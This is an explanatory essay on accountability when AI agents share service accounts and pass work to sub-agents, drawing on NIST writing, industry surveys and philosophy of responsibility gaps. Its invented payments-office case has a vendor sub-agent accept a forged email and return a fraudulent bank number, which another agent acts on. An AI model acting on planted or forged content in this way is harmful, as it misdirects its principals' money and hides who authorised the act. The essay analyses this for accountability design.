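# Who Answers When AI Agents Act Under Shared Accounts and in Chains

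## Shared accounts and chains of AI agents

An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to choose and carry out actions in other computer systems, such as answering mail, changing records or moving money. Organisations run these agents in their ordinary business software, often under accounts that people or other programs also use, and one agent may hand parts of its work to another. When an agent's action does harm, the organisation's records may identify the account but not who or what was using it, who had authorised the action, or who should answer for it. Tying actions to identities is a long-standing problem in computer security, and what happens to responsibility when many people contribute to one result is an older question in philosophy, law and public administration.

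### What a log entry proves

Users access a computer system through accounts, which are named entries with permissions attached. To prove that it may use an account, a person or program presents a credential, which is a password, key or token. The system checks the credential, a step called authentication. It then checks whether the account may do the particular thing requested, such as reading a file or changing a bank detail, a step called authorisation. If the request passes both checks, the system carries it out and usually logs the account's name, the action and the time.

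Many accounts belong to a system rather than a person. These service accounts, or system identities, let programs run at night and carry on after the employee who set them up has left. Such programs commonly present an API key or a bearer token. An API, or application programming interface, is the set of commands through which one program makes requests of another, and an API key is a fixed string that opens the API to whoever sends it. A bearer token is a string that a system issues, for instance after an employee clicks "allow". Anyone who holds the token can use it, though it can carry limits on what they may do.

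Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) write in *Back to the Future*, a NIST post on agents and identity, that static API keys and bearer tokens do not prove identity. Any person or service with the key can call the API, and a long-lived bearer token contains no cryptographic proof that the party presenting it is its rightful holder. People also leave keys and tokens unprotected in configuration files, and sometimes in logs.

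An entry under an account's name therefore proves only that someone or something presented a valid credential for that account. Which person or program did so has to be inferred. That inference is fairly safe when a single party holds the credential and guards it well, but it weakens with each additional holder. It can also fail when a credential is stolen, as in the Salesloft Drift breach of 2025, which Markovic (2026) describes in *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it*. Customers had given Drift, an AI chat tool, tokens for access to their data. Attackers stole these tokens and used them to copy Salesforce records belonging to hundreds of firms. The tokens were genuine even though the attackers had no right to them. A shared credential, meaning one that more than one person, program or agent uses, raises the same doubt without any theft, because several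 parties hold it legitimately.

### Agents, sub-agents and chains

Programs shared service accounts long before AI agents existed, and the practice was tolerable partly because the programs were predictable. An engineer can read a script that pays invoices every night and know what it will do. AI agents are less predictable. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST concept paper, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) describe systems that take in instructions, use them to fetch further information, process the results, possibly act, and return a response. An agent may go back and forth between its model and its tools many times before it finishes. Booth and colleagues ask how to set least privilege for an agent (the smallest set of permissions that lets it do its job) when nobody can fully predict which actions the job will require. The same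 unpredictability makes investigations harder, because an investigator who knows that an agent had access to an account can infer rather little about what the agent did with it.

Agents can also give tasks to other agents, which are then called sub-agents. A chain is the whole sequence in which a person gives a task to an agent, which passes parts of it to other agents or tools, some of which may belong to other companies. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts on behalf of.

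Every agent in a chain needs access to the systems it uses, and the quickest way to provide it is often to lend the agent an existing credential. Fisher and Galluzzo report that it has quickly become common for people to give agents their personal and work credentials. Some people run an agent on their own computer under their local user account, which gives it all of that account's permissions. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, includes a feature for asking the user questions, and an agent can use it to request a password partway through a task. The protocol's documentation warns against using the feature for sensitive information.

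NIST objects to lent credentials because access management can support accountability only if it verifies both the identity and the permissions of whoever is completing a transaction, and a lent credential defeats the identity check. Losing that check matters most when the parties need non-repudiation, the assurance that whoever carried out a transaction cannot credibly deny it later. Fisher and Galluzzo give financial transactions and the sharing of health information as examples. They want each agent to have its own identifier and credentials, bound to the identity of the user or system that operates it, so that the agent visibly acts as itself on another's behalf (delegation) and does not impersonate anyone. They do not think that asking a person to approve each step can make up for a missing identity, since people who see too many requests start clicking "allow" without reading.

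According to the post, much of the technology for this already exists for companies that control their own agents. Consumer services are harder because a shop or a bank has little control over its customers' agents, and it may struggle to tell an agent from a customer if the customer has shared a password. Practical guidance from NIST is still on the way. In February 2026, Booth and colleagues listed "non-repudiation for agent actions and binding back to human authorization" among their open questions. The project page of NIST's cybersecurity centre, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (SI stands for "super intelligence", the page's term for AI), has a summary of the comments received and a request for more. It does not yet have the practice guide described in the concept paper as the final product.

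### How common sharing is

Fisher and Galluzzo draw on public comments and industry conversations, and give no figure for how many organisations let agents borrow credentials. Several companies that sell software in this area have tried to measure it.

The largest survey, of nearly 9,000 developers, architects and executives, comes from Postman, which makes tools for building APIs (Pogorelec, 2026, *AI agent API security hasn't caught up with agents already running*). A quarter of the organisations had agents calling their APIs in production. Three in ten respondents let agents log in with the same credentials as any other API client, and about four in ten had not worked out how credentials and identity should work for agents at all. About a third of the companies had given every agent its own identity.

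Postman sorted survey respondents by how "API-first" they were, that is, whether they design the API before the software around it. The API-first companies were more likely to keep an inventory of their agents and to name an owner for each, yet, surprisingly, 43.2 per cent of them let agents share ordinary credentials, against 23.0 per cent of the companies that were not API-first at all. Pogorelec connects this with the larger number of agents that API-first companies run. That is plausible, but the survey shows only a correlation, and its API-first group leans towards executives and directors, who may not know their teams' day-to-day practices. If the explanation holds, keeping an inventory and naming owners does not stop an organisation from sharing credentials once its agents multiply.

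Baron (2026), in *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI*, asked what identities agents use when they act. Respondents could give more than one answer. Forty-three per cent said agents used shared or generic service accounts, 31 per cent said they used human users' identities, and 36 per cent said they had dedicated identities. Another 52 per cent reported using an application or workload identity, which belongs to a piece of running software and may or may not identify a single agent. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, ran the survey, which had only 228 responses. Aembit, which sells identity management for agents, paid for it and helped write the questions.

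Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), the press release on the survey, gives its best-known figure: 68 per cent of organisations cannot clearly tell what an agent did from what a person did. In the survey itself, 32 per cent could tell the two apart "very clearly", and the 68 per cent are all the others, including any who could do so moderately well. In the same survey, 69 per cent agreed that they could trace an agent's actions back to the context or person that set them off, though only 25 per cent agreed strongly. That confidence is unproven until an incident tests it, but the answers do not suggest that most organisations have little idea what their agents did.

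Nudge Security, a security company, analysed usage data from its customers' systems instead of surveying them. Markovic reports that the median organisation with any agents had seven, and about 44 per cent had more than ten. Some platforms give an agent its own account, but often the agent uses the access of the employee who built it or a connection that a whole team shares. In those cases, the company says, "Your logs show the employee, not the agent". How often this happens is unclear, and Nudge Security's customers may not be typical.

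All three companies have a commercial interest in the subject, and their questions differ too much for the results to be averaged. But they agree that sharing accounts is ordinary practice, in well-run organisations as well as careless ones. Fewer than a quarter of the organisations in Postman's survey keep a list of the agents they run, so many would also struggle to work out which agents could have been responsible for an incident.

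### The payments office

In an invented example, an invoices team and a refunds team in a city's payments office each run an AI agent. Both agents and a nightly script use one service account, svc-pay, which has permission to change suppliers' bank details and make payments.

A caseworker asks the refunds agent to clear a backlog. The agent passes the supplier lookups to an outside vendor's sub-agent. The sub-agent reads a forged email saying that supplier 3317 has moved to a new bank, treats it as genuine, and returns the new account number. The refunds agent puts the change and the payment into a batch of 140 items, and an approver accepts the whole batch with one click. The refunds agent then changes the bank details through svc-pay, and €48,000 goes to the wrong account. The log records the change only as "svc-pay updated supplier 3317 at 14:02."

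The forger committed the fraud, but the city may never find them, and doing so would not explain how the office came to pay them. Several people and organisations in and around the office might have to explain that.

| Candidate | Connection with the payment |
|---|---|
| Caseworker | Asked the refunds agent to clear the backlog |
| Approver | Accepted 140 items with one click |
| Engineer | Issued svc-pay, the account that all three programs use |
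| Head of the office | Is in charge of both teams and of how they work |
| Refunds team | Runs the agent that passed the look-ups to the vendor |
| Invoices team | Runs another agent on the same account |
| Vendor | Supplies the sub-agent that accepted the forged email |
| The model's developer | Made the AI model that drives the agents |

The office has three separate things to find out: which actor changed the bank details, on whose authority, and who must answer for it.

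Attribution means establishing who or what performed a recorded act. From the log line alone, an investigator cannot tell whether it was the refunds agent, the invoices agent, the nightly script, or an employee or intruder with a copy of the key. The invoices team is on the list only because its agent, which did nothing, would have left the same log line. Even a log that named the refunds agent would omit the sub-agent, which supplied the false number but never used svc-pay.

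The system authorised the request because the account had permission to change bank details. But an account's permission is different from a person's instruction. The caseworker asked for a cleared backlog, and it is uncertain whether that request covered altering a supplier's bank details or sending look-ups to another company. The approver accepted the change with one click, as part of a batch of 140 items. Checking the account's permissions will not settle whether that click authorised each item, including one that the approver never read.

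Answerability means having to explain and justify an act to someone entitled to ask, who here might be the supplier, an auditor or the city council. A person can be answerable for an act they neither performed nor ordered, as the head of the office may be. Answerability is distinct from deserving blame and from legally owing compensation. Organisations have no settled custom for deciding who is answerable. When Baron asked who bears responsibility after an agent does something unintended, 28 per cent of respondents named security or IT teams, 25 per cent development or engineering, and 18 per cent business or product owners. Nine per cent said that several teams share it, and 15 per cent were unsure. Only 6 per cent named the user who had set the agent to work, who in the payments office is the caseworker.

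## What a responsibility gap is

The people in the payments office are responsible for the lost €48,000 in different senses of the word. Someone is causally responsible for a harm if they contributed to it. The caseworker did so by starting the work, and the sub-agent by returning the forger's account number. A storm that blows down a fence is responsible in this sense too. Philosophers call the duty to prevent harm forward-looking or active responsibility. The engineer who issues an account, for example, has a duty to limit what it can do, even if nothing ever goes wrong. Answerability, the duty to explain and justify, arises only once the harm is done.

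*Artificial agents* (Veluwenkamp and Hindriks, 2024) gives three conditions for blame. The person must be a moral agent, able to recognise moral reasons and act on them. They must have performed the act or caused the result. And they must have known, or at least should have known, that it was wrong or would turn out badly. Someone who meets all three can still escape blame through a justification, such as a more important duty, or an excuse, such as coercion.

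Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, distinguishes blame from a moral duty to compensate for damage one has caused, and that duty from legal liability. Whoever was at fault, the city probably still owes supplier 3317 its money, since paying a thief does not normally settle a debt. "Nobody is responsible for the payment" is therefore false if it means that nobody caused the loss or that nobody owes the supplier anything. Philosophers have argued over a third meaning, that nobody deserves blame.

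### Matthias's argument

The term "responsibility gap" dates from 2004, when Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* that the usual way of assigning responsibility no longer works for machines that learn. Usually, the operator is responsible for a machine that works as its manufacturer specified, and the manufacturer is responsible for one that does not. The operating manual transfers control from the manufacturer to the operator because it describes what the operator should expect. Even a candle has an implicit manual. If the owner burns the house down while using the candle properly, the owner is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.

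Sometimes nobody is responsible under the rule. Matthias imagines a NASA technician steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with radio signals that take twenty minutes to arrive. The vehicle falls into a hole. Nobody would blame the technician, and society bears the loss.

Now suppose the vehicle steers itself and learns. It stores pictures of the ground it has crossed, with an estimate of how difficult each stretch was to cross, and uses them to choose its route. It falls into a hole again, though the operator gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can reply that the algorithm was suitable and correctly written, and that the vehicle acted on information it gathered after landing. Matthias gives a similar example of lifts that adapt to the traffic in an office tower. One leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the executive misses an important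 meeting. The manufacturer might be able to prove that waiting times will approach the best possible average, but still could not have predicted this wait.

The general argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A person deserves blame for an outcome only if they had enough control over it and could foresee it.
2. With a learning machine, no person has enough control or foresight.
3. The machine cannot deserve blame.
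4. So nobody deserves blame for what the machine does.

Matthias spends most of the article arguing that programmers have gradually lost control of their machines. A programmer who writes every line can find and correct every error. Nobody can inspect a neural network to see what it has learned; they can only test it. A machine that keeps learning while in use must make mistakes, because it learns by trying things out. A software agent also works out of its creator's sight, so the creator may not hear of a fault until much later. Having an expert supervise each machine does not help when the machine has better information or acts too fast to follow. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or find a way to address the gap in its morals and law.

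### The premises in the payments office

Unlike Matthias's machines, the refunds agent need not learn anything while it runs. Its AI model can stay exactly the same while its actions vary with every email it reads. Matthias's argument can still cover this case, since he also says that a programmer who gives up control gives part of it to the machine's surroundings. In the payments office, those surroundings included a forger who wanted to mislead the agent, whereas the people who use a lift have no wish to mislead it.

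The forger plainly deserves blame, but it is unclear whether anyone else is also to blame for letting the forgery succeed.

In simple cases, it is hard to deny that blame requires control and foresight. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* gives the example of a careful driver who has the car checked regularly and is blameless when a wheel comes off without warning. But the control can come earlier than the harm, so a drunk driver who is unable to steer may still deserve blame for getting into the car. Blame also cannot require full knowledge and control, because people rarely have either and almost everybody would be excused for almost everything. Vallor and Vierkant (2024), in *Find the Gap*, cite evidence from cognitive science that humans often do not know what they are doing or govern it well, and they call these two conditions a red herring in the debate about AI. If the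 premise requires only partial knowledge and control, the approver who could not have foreseen a forged email about supplier 3317 may still deserve blame for knowingly accepting 140 items unread. That depends on things like how much time the office gave them and what it had told them the click was for.

The claim that nobody had enough control is weaker. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that users, developers and deployers all lack complete control of an AI agent, and that even the user who instructs it cannot predict what it will do, because it may be diverted by errors or by instructions that outsiders have planted. All this holds in the payments office, but blame does not require complete control. Königs imagines an engineer who builds a self-driving vehicle, cannot predict how it will behave, makes no effort to reduce the risks and sends it out anyway. When it injures bystanders,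 the engineer is to blame for being careless, even though the vehicle was unpredictable.

Likewise, nobody in the office could have predicted this email, but forged requests to change bank details are a familiar fraud. Someone could have required a phone call to the supplier before any change. The engineer could have separated the power to change bank details from the power to pay, and the head of the office could have forbidden bulk approvals. If they had taken every reasonable precaution and the fraud had still succeeded, Matthias's conclusion would hold for this payment. As things stand, it holds for the agent's particular mistake but probably not for the arrangements that allowed it.

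Matthias assumes that the machine cannot be blamed. *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* challenges that assumption, and the philosopher Christian List has suggested treating some AI systems like companies, which many people already hold responsible as groups. Even if these arguments succeed, they would do little for the payments office. The supplier wants its money and the council wants an explanation, but an agent that deserved blame could not repay the supplier or face the council's questions as an official can. The office would also have to know which agent to blame, and it cannot tell that from its log.

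### Four gaps and their causes

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, think that Matthias described only one kind of gap. They revise the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's classic list of the senses of responsibility and identify four gaps, whose causes are partly technical and partly organisational.

A culpability gap exists when people cause an avoidable harm and each has a legitimate excuse. With an automated car, for example, a driver, a carmaker, software suppliers, a traffic regulator and a licensing agency may all have contributed to a crash that none of them could have predicted or prevented alone. The causes include the number of contributors and software that behaves unpredictably and that nobody can fully explain. The software is new, but large organisations have long produced harms for which no single member is to blame.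 This is known as the problem of many hands. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worry that people with a ready excuse will take less care and that victims will go without compensation. The public may also look for a scapegoat. In the payments office that would probably be the approver, whose click was the last human act before the money left.

A moral accountability gap arises when people lose the ability to explain their actions to one another. A doctor who relies on an AI diagnosis, for example, may be unable to tell the patient what it is based on. This happens partly because the model is opaque, but also because people in a long sequence of decisions lose track of their own part in it and companies keep their technology secret from competitors. If a colleague asks the caseworker why the supplier's bank details changed, the caseworker can say little more than that the agent changed them.

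A public accountability gap exists when public officials cannot give the explanations they owe to a forum, such as a court or an elected council. These gaps arise largely from how governments organise their work. Much of the discretion once held by caseworkers who met citizens face to face has moved to programmers and data analysts. Outsiders seldom examine their work, and many of them work for private firms that do not answer to voters. Agencies also exchange so much data that a citizen may be unable to find out where an error began. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Virginia Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality*, which describes contractors who could not or would not say why the welfare systems they had built for some US states went wrong. The city council may have no power to question the vendor, even though it can question the head of the payments office.

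An active responsibility gap arises before any harm occurs. The people who design or use a system may not realise that preventing harm is part of their job, or may know it but lack the skill or will to do it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe a manager who sincerely believes that a product's effects on its users' privacy are someone else's concern, and soldiers who know the laws of war but have too little training with a new weapon to comply with them. A shared account makes this gap more likely. Both teams and the engineer use or maintain svc-pay, and each can assume that another is watching it.

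The four gaps do not include compensation. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, mentions a European Commission report on autonomous vehicles that treats compensation as a separate gap. The separation makes sense in the payments office, because the city can pay the supplier without knowing who was at fault.

### Hiding a responsible person and removing one

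When no culprit has been found, there may be one who is hard to identify, or there may be none. In *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, Veluwenkamp (2025) considers the usual concept of a responsibility gap defective and proposes two replacements. The first, an epistemic responsibility gap, is difficulty in identifying who is to blame. The second, a control misalignment, is a fault in how control is distributed, whether or not anyone can identify a culprit.

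Veluwenkamp had already developed a similar idea with Hindriks, called a "control gap". An agent has a control gap if its actual control over events falls short of the moral control it should have, or should at least imitate. They include imitation because a machine with no grasp of morality can still behave as if it had one. They judge control by the risk an agent poses to others. A careful driver dazzled by the sun may have an accident as terrible as a drunk driver's, but only the drunk driver has exposed others to unacceptable risk. Machines and organisations can also pose unacceptable risks. The people who design, maintain and regulate them, whom Veluwenkamp and Hindriks call "enablers", have a duty to reduce those risks.

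Suppose the payments office had a perfect record of who did what and what each of them knew. If the record identified someone who deserved blame, the gap was epistemic. If it showed only people who had been in no position to prevent the payment, better records would not have helped. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) mentions examples of both situations. Someone may hide their control of an agent behind anonymous shell companies, or an agent's owner may die while the agent keeps working. A perfect record would identify the person behind the companies, but it would trace the orphaned agent only to an owner who is dead.

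By this test, a shared account mostly hides the people who are answerable. The refunds team runs the agent that changed the bank details, and it is still answerable even though two other programs use the same key. A log that recorded which of the three programs acted would identify the team. But sharing also affects control, because a shared account needs every permission that any of its users needs. If only the invoices agent had reason to change bank details, the refunds agent could do so only because the two shared svc-pay. A better log would not fix this misalignment, because the office still could not withdraw the permission from one agent without withdrawing it from the other.

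A chain is more likely to leave nobody responsible, because each hand-off can separate information from the power to act on it. The vendor's sub-agent had read the forged email but could not make payments. The refunds agent could make payments but received only an account number. The approver could have stopped everything but saw one line among 140, and the caseworker may not have known that the vendor was involved. Even a perfect record might show that nobody had both the information and the power.

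*Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence* attributes responsibility gaps to how people structure delegation, not to complexity. If the sub-agent had been required to return the email along with the account number, the chain would have been just as long, but the refunds team could have set its agent to stop at any change of bank and ask a person to check the source. Chains can also hide the people involved, for instance when a vendor keeps no records or refuses to share them.

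### The case against responsibility gaps

However, someone designed that chain and may be to blame for designing it badly. This thought leads Veluwenkamp and Hindriks to deny that responsibility gaps exist. Their definition of a gap requires that blame be fitting and that there be nobody to blame. They argue that if blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame someone, and nobody can have a reason to do what is impossible. It must therefore be possible to blame someone, so the definition contradicts itself.

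They also explain why people think they see gaps. Sometimes the harm was an accident and blame was never appropriate. In other cases somebody is indirectly to blame for something they did earlier. If a factory's safety officers leave out a safeguard and a machine injures a worker, the machine's operators have an excuse but the safety officers do not. Even a person who uses an agent to escape blame is to blame for doing so.

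Whether the idea of a responsibility gap is contradictory depends on how a gap is defined. Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility gaps*, defines it as a mismatch between the responsibility that leading theories allow us to assign and the larger amount that strong intuitions demand. Such a mismatch is possible, though the intuitions may be wrong rather than the theories.

Daniel Tigard takes roughly that view in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*. As Danaher summarises the argument, responsibility for the machine's act leads back either to some human, who can then be held responsible, or to nobody. If it leads to nobody and the machine is not a fit subject for blame, then it was a mistake to demand a culprit, and failing to find one leaves no gap.

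Königs leaves room for gaps but asks their defenders to say when they occur. They would have to identify conduct that is blameless with an autonomous machine but would be blameworthy with an ordinary one. This is difficult, because carelessness and malice are blameworthy with either kind of machine, and people who take due care are usually blameless with either. The argument is a strong challenge to Matthias, but it covers only part of the payments office case. Königs stipulates that one engineer designs, builds and operates the vehicle alone, in order to leave out the problem of many hands, although he expects some of his conclusions to carry over. In the office, the carelessness may consist of several small lapses by different people, none serious enough to match a loss of €48,000.

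Königs adds that gaps would not matter much even if they did occur. Champagne, in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, replies that a responsibility gap that bothers nobody makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers nobody. The dispute is partly about words. Königs notes that if a gap is defined as a problematic absence of responsibility, his claim would simply be that there are no gaps.

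Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller also defend existing practices. Bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions, and society accepts that nobody is to blame if the risk was as low as technology allowed and fairly spread. They argue that AI should be treated the same way. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that engineers know what reasonable care means for a bridge, but what it means for AI is disputed. Their reply is persuasive for the payments office, where it is unclear how many items a careful approver may accept at once or how far a careful team may trust another company's agent. It also reduces the problem to setting standards of care, which courts and professional bodies have done for other technologies.

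Kiener disagrees with Matthias in *AI and Responsibility*, finding many responsible people where others find none. The payments office, with its eight candidates, looks more like the situation Kiener describes. The difficulty is then to divide responsibility among them and to stop each from blaming the next. Ordinary people may already think this way. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) reports research by Noh, which found that laypeople spread responsibility across networks of humans and AI systems.

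### Welcoming a gap, or filling it voluntarily

Danaher believes that responsibility gaps can arise and that some of them are beneficial. His argument concerns tragic choices, in which two moral duties conflict and any decision does some wrong. A doctor who can save only one of two patients faces such a choice. People cope by persuading themselves that the choice was not really tragic, by passing it to someone else, or by making it and living with the consequences. Passing it to another person moves the burden onto them. A machine feels no burden, so delegating the choice to it can reduce the burden on people, but only if they accept that nobody is then fully responsible for the outcome.

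Danaher says this is true only sometimes, and that some automated systems make tragic choices harder to bear. The argument does not excuse the payments office, because nobody had a duty to pay a thief. It would be relevant if the refunds agent had to decide which of several desperate claimants to pay first, but even then a claimant who had to wait could reasonably ask the city for an explanation.

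People might instead accept responsibility that nobody can force on them. In *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI*, Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby (2023) imagine a radiologist who suspects a tumour is malignant, while an AI system with a better record classifies it as benign. The radiologist defers and orders no biopsy, and the patient dies. Lang and colleagues do not think the radiologist is fully to blame, but they think the radiologist could still accept responsibility.

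Lang and colleagues draw on Kiener, who asks in *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?* whether a person can take on responsibility for harm caused by AI simply by saying so. They think that saying "it was my fault" can have this effect even when the speaker does not strictly deserve the blame. In their view, refusing to take responsibility would not be blameworthy, but it would still be wrong, because everyone involved chose a system they could not fully understand and knew that it would sometimes err. One objection is that this punishes a doctor for following the better judgement. They reply that no one should bear the burden alone. The hospital and its staff would take responsibility for explaining the diagnosis and making amends, and the developers for anticipating errors and preventing their recurrence.

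The same division would suit the payments office fairly well. The city would explain the loss to the supplier and pay what it owes, while the vendor and the model's developer would work on making the sub-agent harder to deceive. Lang and colleagues leave open whether their proposal applies outside medicine, but they think it may work where organisations have a clear structure, as a city office does. A chain that runs through several companies may lack that structure, and a vendor that has never dealt with supplier 3317 has little reason to volunteer, especially if the only record of the change names svc-pay.

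## The problem of many hands

Governments struggled with the problem of many hands long before AI agents existed. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson explains that so many officials contribute to a decision, and in such different ways, that it is difficult to ascribe moral responsibility for it to any of them. He thinks the usual solutions, blaming the top official or blaming everybody, distort the idea of responsibility. He would instead judge each person by what they did, what they knew and what they were free to do.

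### Neither the top official nor everybody

On the hierarchical view, which Max Weber held, responsibility falls on the person highest in the chain of authority, who in the payments office is the head. Wikisum's *Thompson*, an anonymous set of student notes on the article, records two objections. The first is that superiors have only imperfect control over their subordinates, so it is wrong to blame them for everything their subordinates do. The second is that politicians readily "accept full responsibility" because it cuts the inquiry short, while hardly anyone believes they were at fault. *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (Thompson, 2014) adds that leaders who perform this ritual usually suffer few consequences. If the head of the payments office apologised to the council the day after the fraud, the council might never ask why three programs shared svc-pay.

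On the collective view, every member of the organisation is equally responsible, or the organisation itself is. According to the notes, Thompson objects that this allows no degrees of responsibility. An engineer who asked for separate accounts, and whose manager refused, would be as much to blame as a colleague who never considered the issue. Thompson accepts that courts may fine organisations, whether or not they count as moral agents, but objects to holding *only* the organisation responsible, since its members will suffer many of the consequences and will have to carry out any reforms.

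That leaves personal responsibility, which has two criteria. The person's act or omission must be a cause of the outcome, and the person must not have acted in ignorance or under compulsion. *Designing Responsibility* (Thompson, 2017) explains the causal criterion more fully. An act is normally a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. Many people pass this test, including the caseworker, because there would have been no batch of payments without the caseworker's request. Picking out one of them as an important cause also requires judging what people in that position ought to do. An oil company executive may contribute less to a spill than the workers on the rig and still be one of its main causes because the executive neglected a duty.

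It also helps to describe the outcome precisely. Perhaps no individual caused "the environmental harm from the oil spill", but particular people failed to take the usual precautions when drilling the well. Similarly, it is hard to find anyone in the payments office who caused the whole €48,000 loss, but easier to find the person who let one account both change bank details and make payments.

### The excuses

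Thompson's method is to take excuses that officials actually give and ask when they succeed.

The approver might say that any colleague would have accepted the batch. This is often true in organisations, where people are easy to replace. But the excuse only shifts responsibility to the colleague, who could say the same about the next person, until nobody is responsible. Thompson therefore widens the causal criterion to include any act that would have been necessary had no other sufficient act been present. According to Wikisum, the excuse may still be acceptable when the fault is fairly harmless or when the replacement would have done worse. Thompson's example of the latter is Kurt Gerstein, a Nazi officer who stayed in his post to keep out a worse successor. An approver who read half of each batch when colleagues read none could make a similar argument.

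The refunds team might say that looking after suppliers' records is not its job. This is a good excuse for people whose position is remote from the events, such as the invoices team, whose agent did nothing. It is a poor excuse for the refunds team, because its own agent changed the record.

The caseworker can point out that the approver acted later and could have stopped the payment. Political advisers make the same excuse when a minister adopts a policy they recommended. Thompson accepts it in some cases, depending on how much influence the adviser had. The caseworker had almost no influence over the bank details, so the excuse is a good one. The vendor's managers could argue that their sub-agent only supplied a number and the city chose to use it. Their excuse is weaker, because nobody at the city had another source for the number and the sub-agent's answer in effect settled where the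 money went. It would be stronger if they had warned the city to confirm any change of bank.

The head of the office may plead ignorance because they had never heard of supplier 3317 and did not know that the agents shared an account. Ignorance is no excuse if it is deliberate or negligent. Thompson requires only that an executive knew mistakes of that kind were probable, not that they foresaw the particular one. For example, a competent executive will expect people to neglect safety if there are strong incentives to finish a job quickly. A head who praises teams for clearing backlogs should likewise expect approvers to stop reading what they approve.

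Finally, the engineer might say, "I had no choice", because management wanted both agents running by Monday. Officials who say this rarely mean it literally. Like Aristotle's sea captain, who must either throw the cargo overboard or lose the ship, they still make a choice. Judging the excuse requires knowing which alternatives the person really had. Thompson suggests that even if US regulators had to allow risky deep-water drilling, they could have made the oil companies spend more on safety. An engineer who had to issue a shared account by Monday could perhaps have set a date for replacing it, or told the head in writing what could go wrong. Such pressure usually reduces blame without removing it.

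### Responsibility for the design

Thompson admits that even where the excuses fail, the remaining blame may not match the harm. In a large disaster, the harm "exceeds even the collective sum of the actions of individuals", however carefully investigators apportion the blame.

In his later papers, Thompson therefore turns from responsibility for outcomes to responsibility for the design of organisations. People who know that a structure is dangerous and have the power to change it are responsible for the harm that follows if they leave it alone. But identifying these people raises the problem of many hands again. Organisations take shape over years, through the decisions of people who may since have left, and the people who knew about a defect may not have been the ones with the power to fix it.

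Thompson proposes assigning responsibility in advance. After a failure, investigators separate structural defects from individual errors. The organisation then appoints particular people as overseers to monitor the structure and to change it or recommend changes. If the same thing happens again, it will be clear whom to blame. In the 2017 paper, Thompson requires overseers to be independent and knowledgeable, so that they cannot later plead compulsion or ignorance. These requirements can conflict, because people often learn how an organisation really works from friends inside it, and friendship makes them less independent. Thompson also insists on new offices, since adding a line to existing job descriptions would not be enough.

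Thompson uses the US commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 to show what goes wrong when investigators avoid identifying individuals. The commission chose not to assign individual blame, and one of its chairs later said that naming culprits would have broken it up. It therefore wrote in its report that "information was not shared" without saying who failed to share it, so a reader cannot tell which office to redesign. Thompson argues that investigators need to know who did what even if they do not want to punish anyone. The payments office has the same difficulty for a different reason. The log shows only svc-pay, so the city does not know whose procedures to change.

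These cases are illustrations, as Thompson says, and do not prove that overseers prevent disasters. An overseer in the payments office would also have no authority over the vendor, but could advise the city to stop using it.

### When no individual is responsible

For Thompson, the problem of many hands is that when many people contribute to an outcome, it is hard to identify which individuals are responsible. *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands* (2015), by Ibo van de Poel, Lambèr Royakkers, Sjoerd Zwart and their co-authors, reserves the term for a gap in responsibility. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, this gap arises when it is reasonable to hold a collective morally responsible for an outcome but not to hold any individual responsible for it. Other theorists distinguish such a gap from a fragmented outcome, where different people are responsible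 for different features of it.

On this definition, the payments office has a problem of many hands only if every individual's excuse succeeds, and some of the excuses above look weak. But the facts could easily have been different. Suppose the head had commissioned a security review, the engineer had followed its advice, and the approver had read every line on a screen that did not mark changes of bank. Each would have done what anyone could reasonably ask. There would then be a true gap, because the office as a whole could still have compared the new account number with the email it came from, and nobody did.

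Van de Poel and colleagues find a separate version of the problem for each sense of responsibility, so an organisation can have a gap in one sense and none in another. Besides duty, accountability, blameworthiness and liability, they include a fifth sense, the virtue of willingly taking on duties. *Moral distance, AI, and the ethics of care*, which draws on earlier work by van de Poel and Zwart, describes the forward-looking version of the problem as a need for collective action. In the payments office, this version would be much the same as an active responsibility gap.

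The kind of collective also matters. The payments office is an organised group. The city, the vendor and the model's developer are closer to what van de Poel and colleagues call an occasional collection, whose members have no common aim but could reasonably be expected to organise themselves to avoid a harm. Van de Poel and colleagues suggest letting the participants help decide how to divide responsibility, hoping that reflection will lead them to agree on what is fair. The reviewer doubts this, since people with different moral theories may also disagree about fairness. The city and the vendor could at least divide responsibility between themselves by contract, though supplier 3317 would have no say.

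### When some of the hands are software

The many hands Thompson describes all belong to people, who can object to an instruction and explain themselves afterwards. An agent does not need an excuse because nobody can properly blame it, unless the minority of philosophers who think AI systems can be blameworthy are right. This limits the excuses available to the people around it. The caseworker can point to the approver, a person who can take over the responsibility. If only the refunds agent had stood between the request and the payment, the caseworker would have had no one to point to and would have had to plead ignorance, on the grounds that they could not have expected the agent to change bank details. By Thompson's test, that excuse gets weaker as it becomes common knowledge that outsiders can deceive agents.

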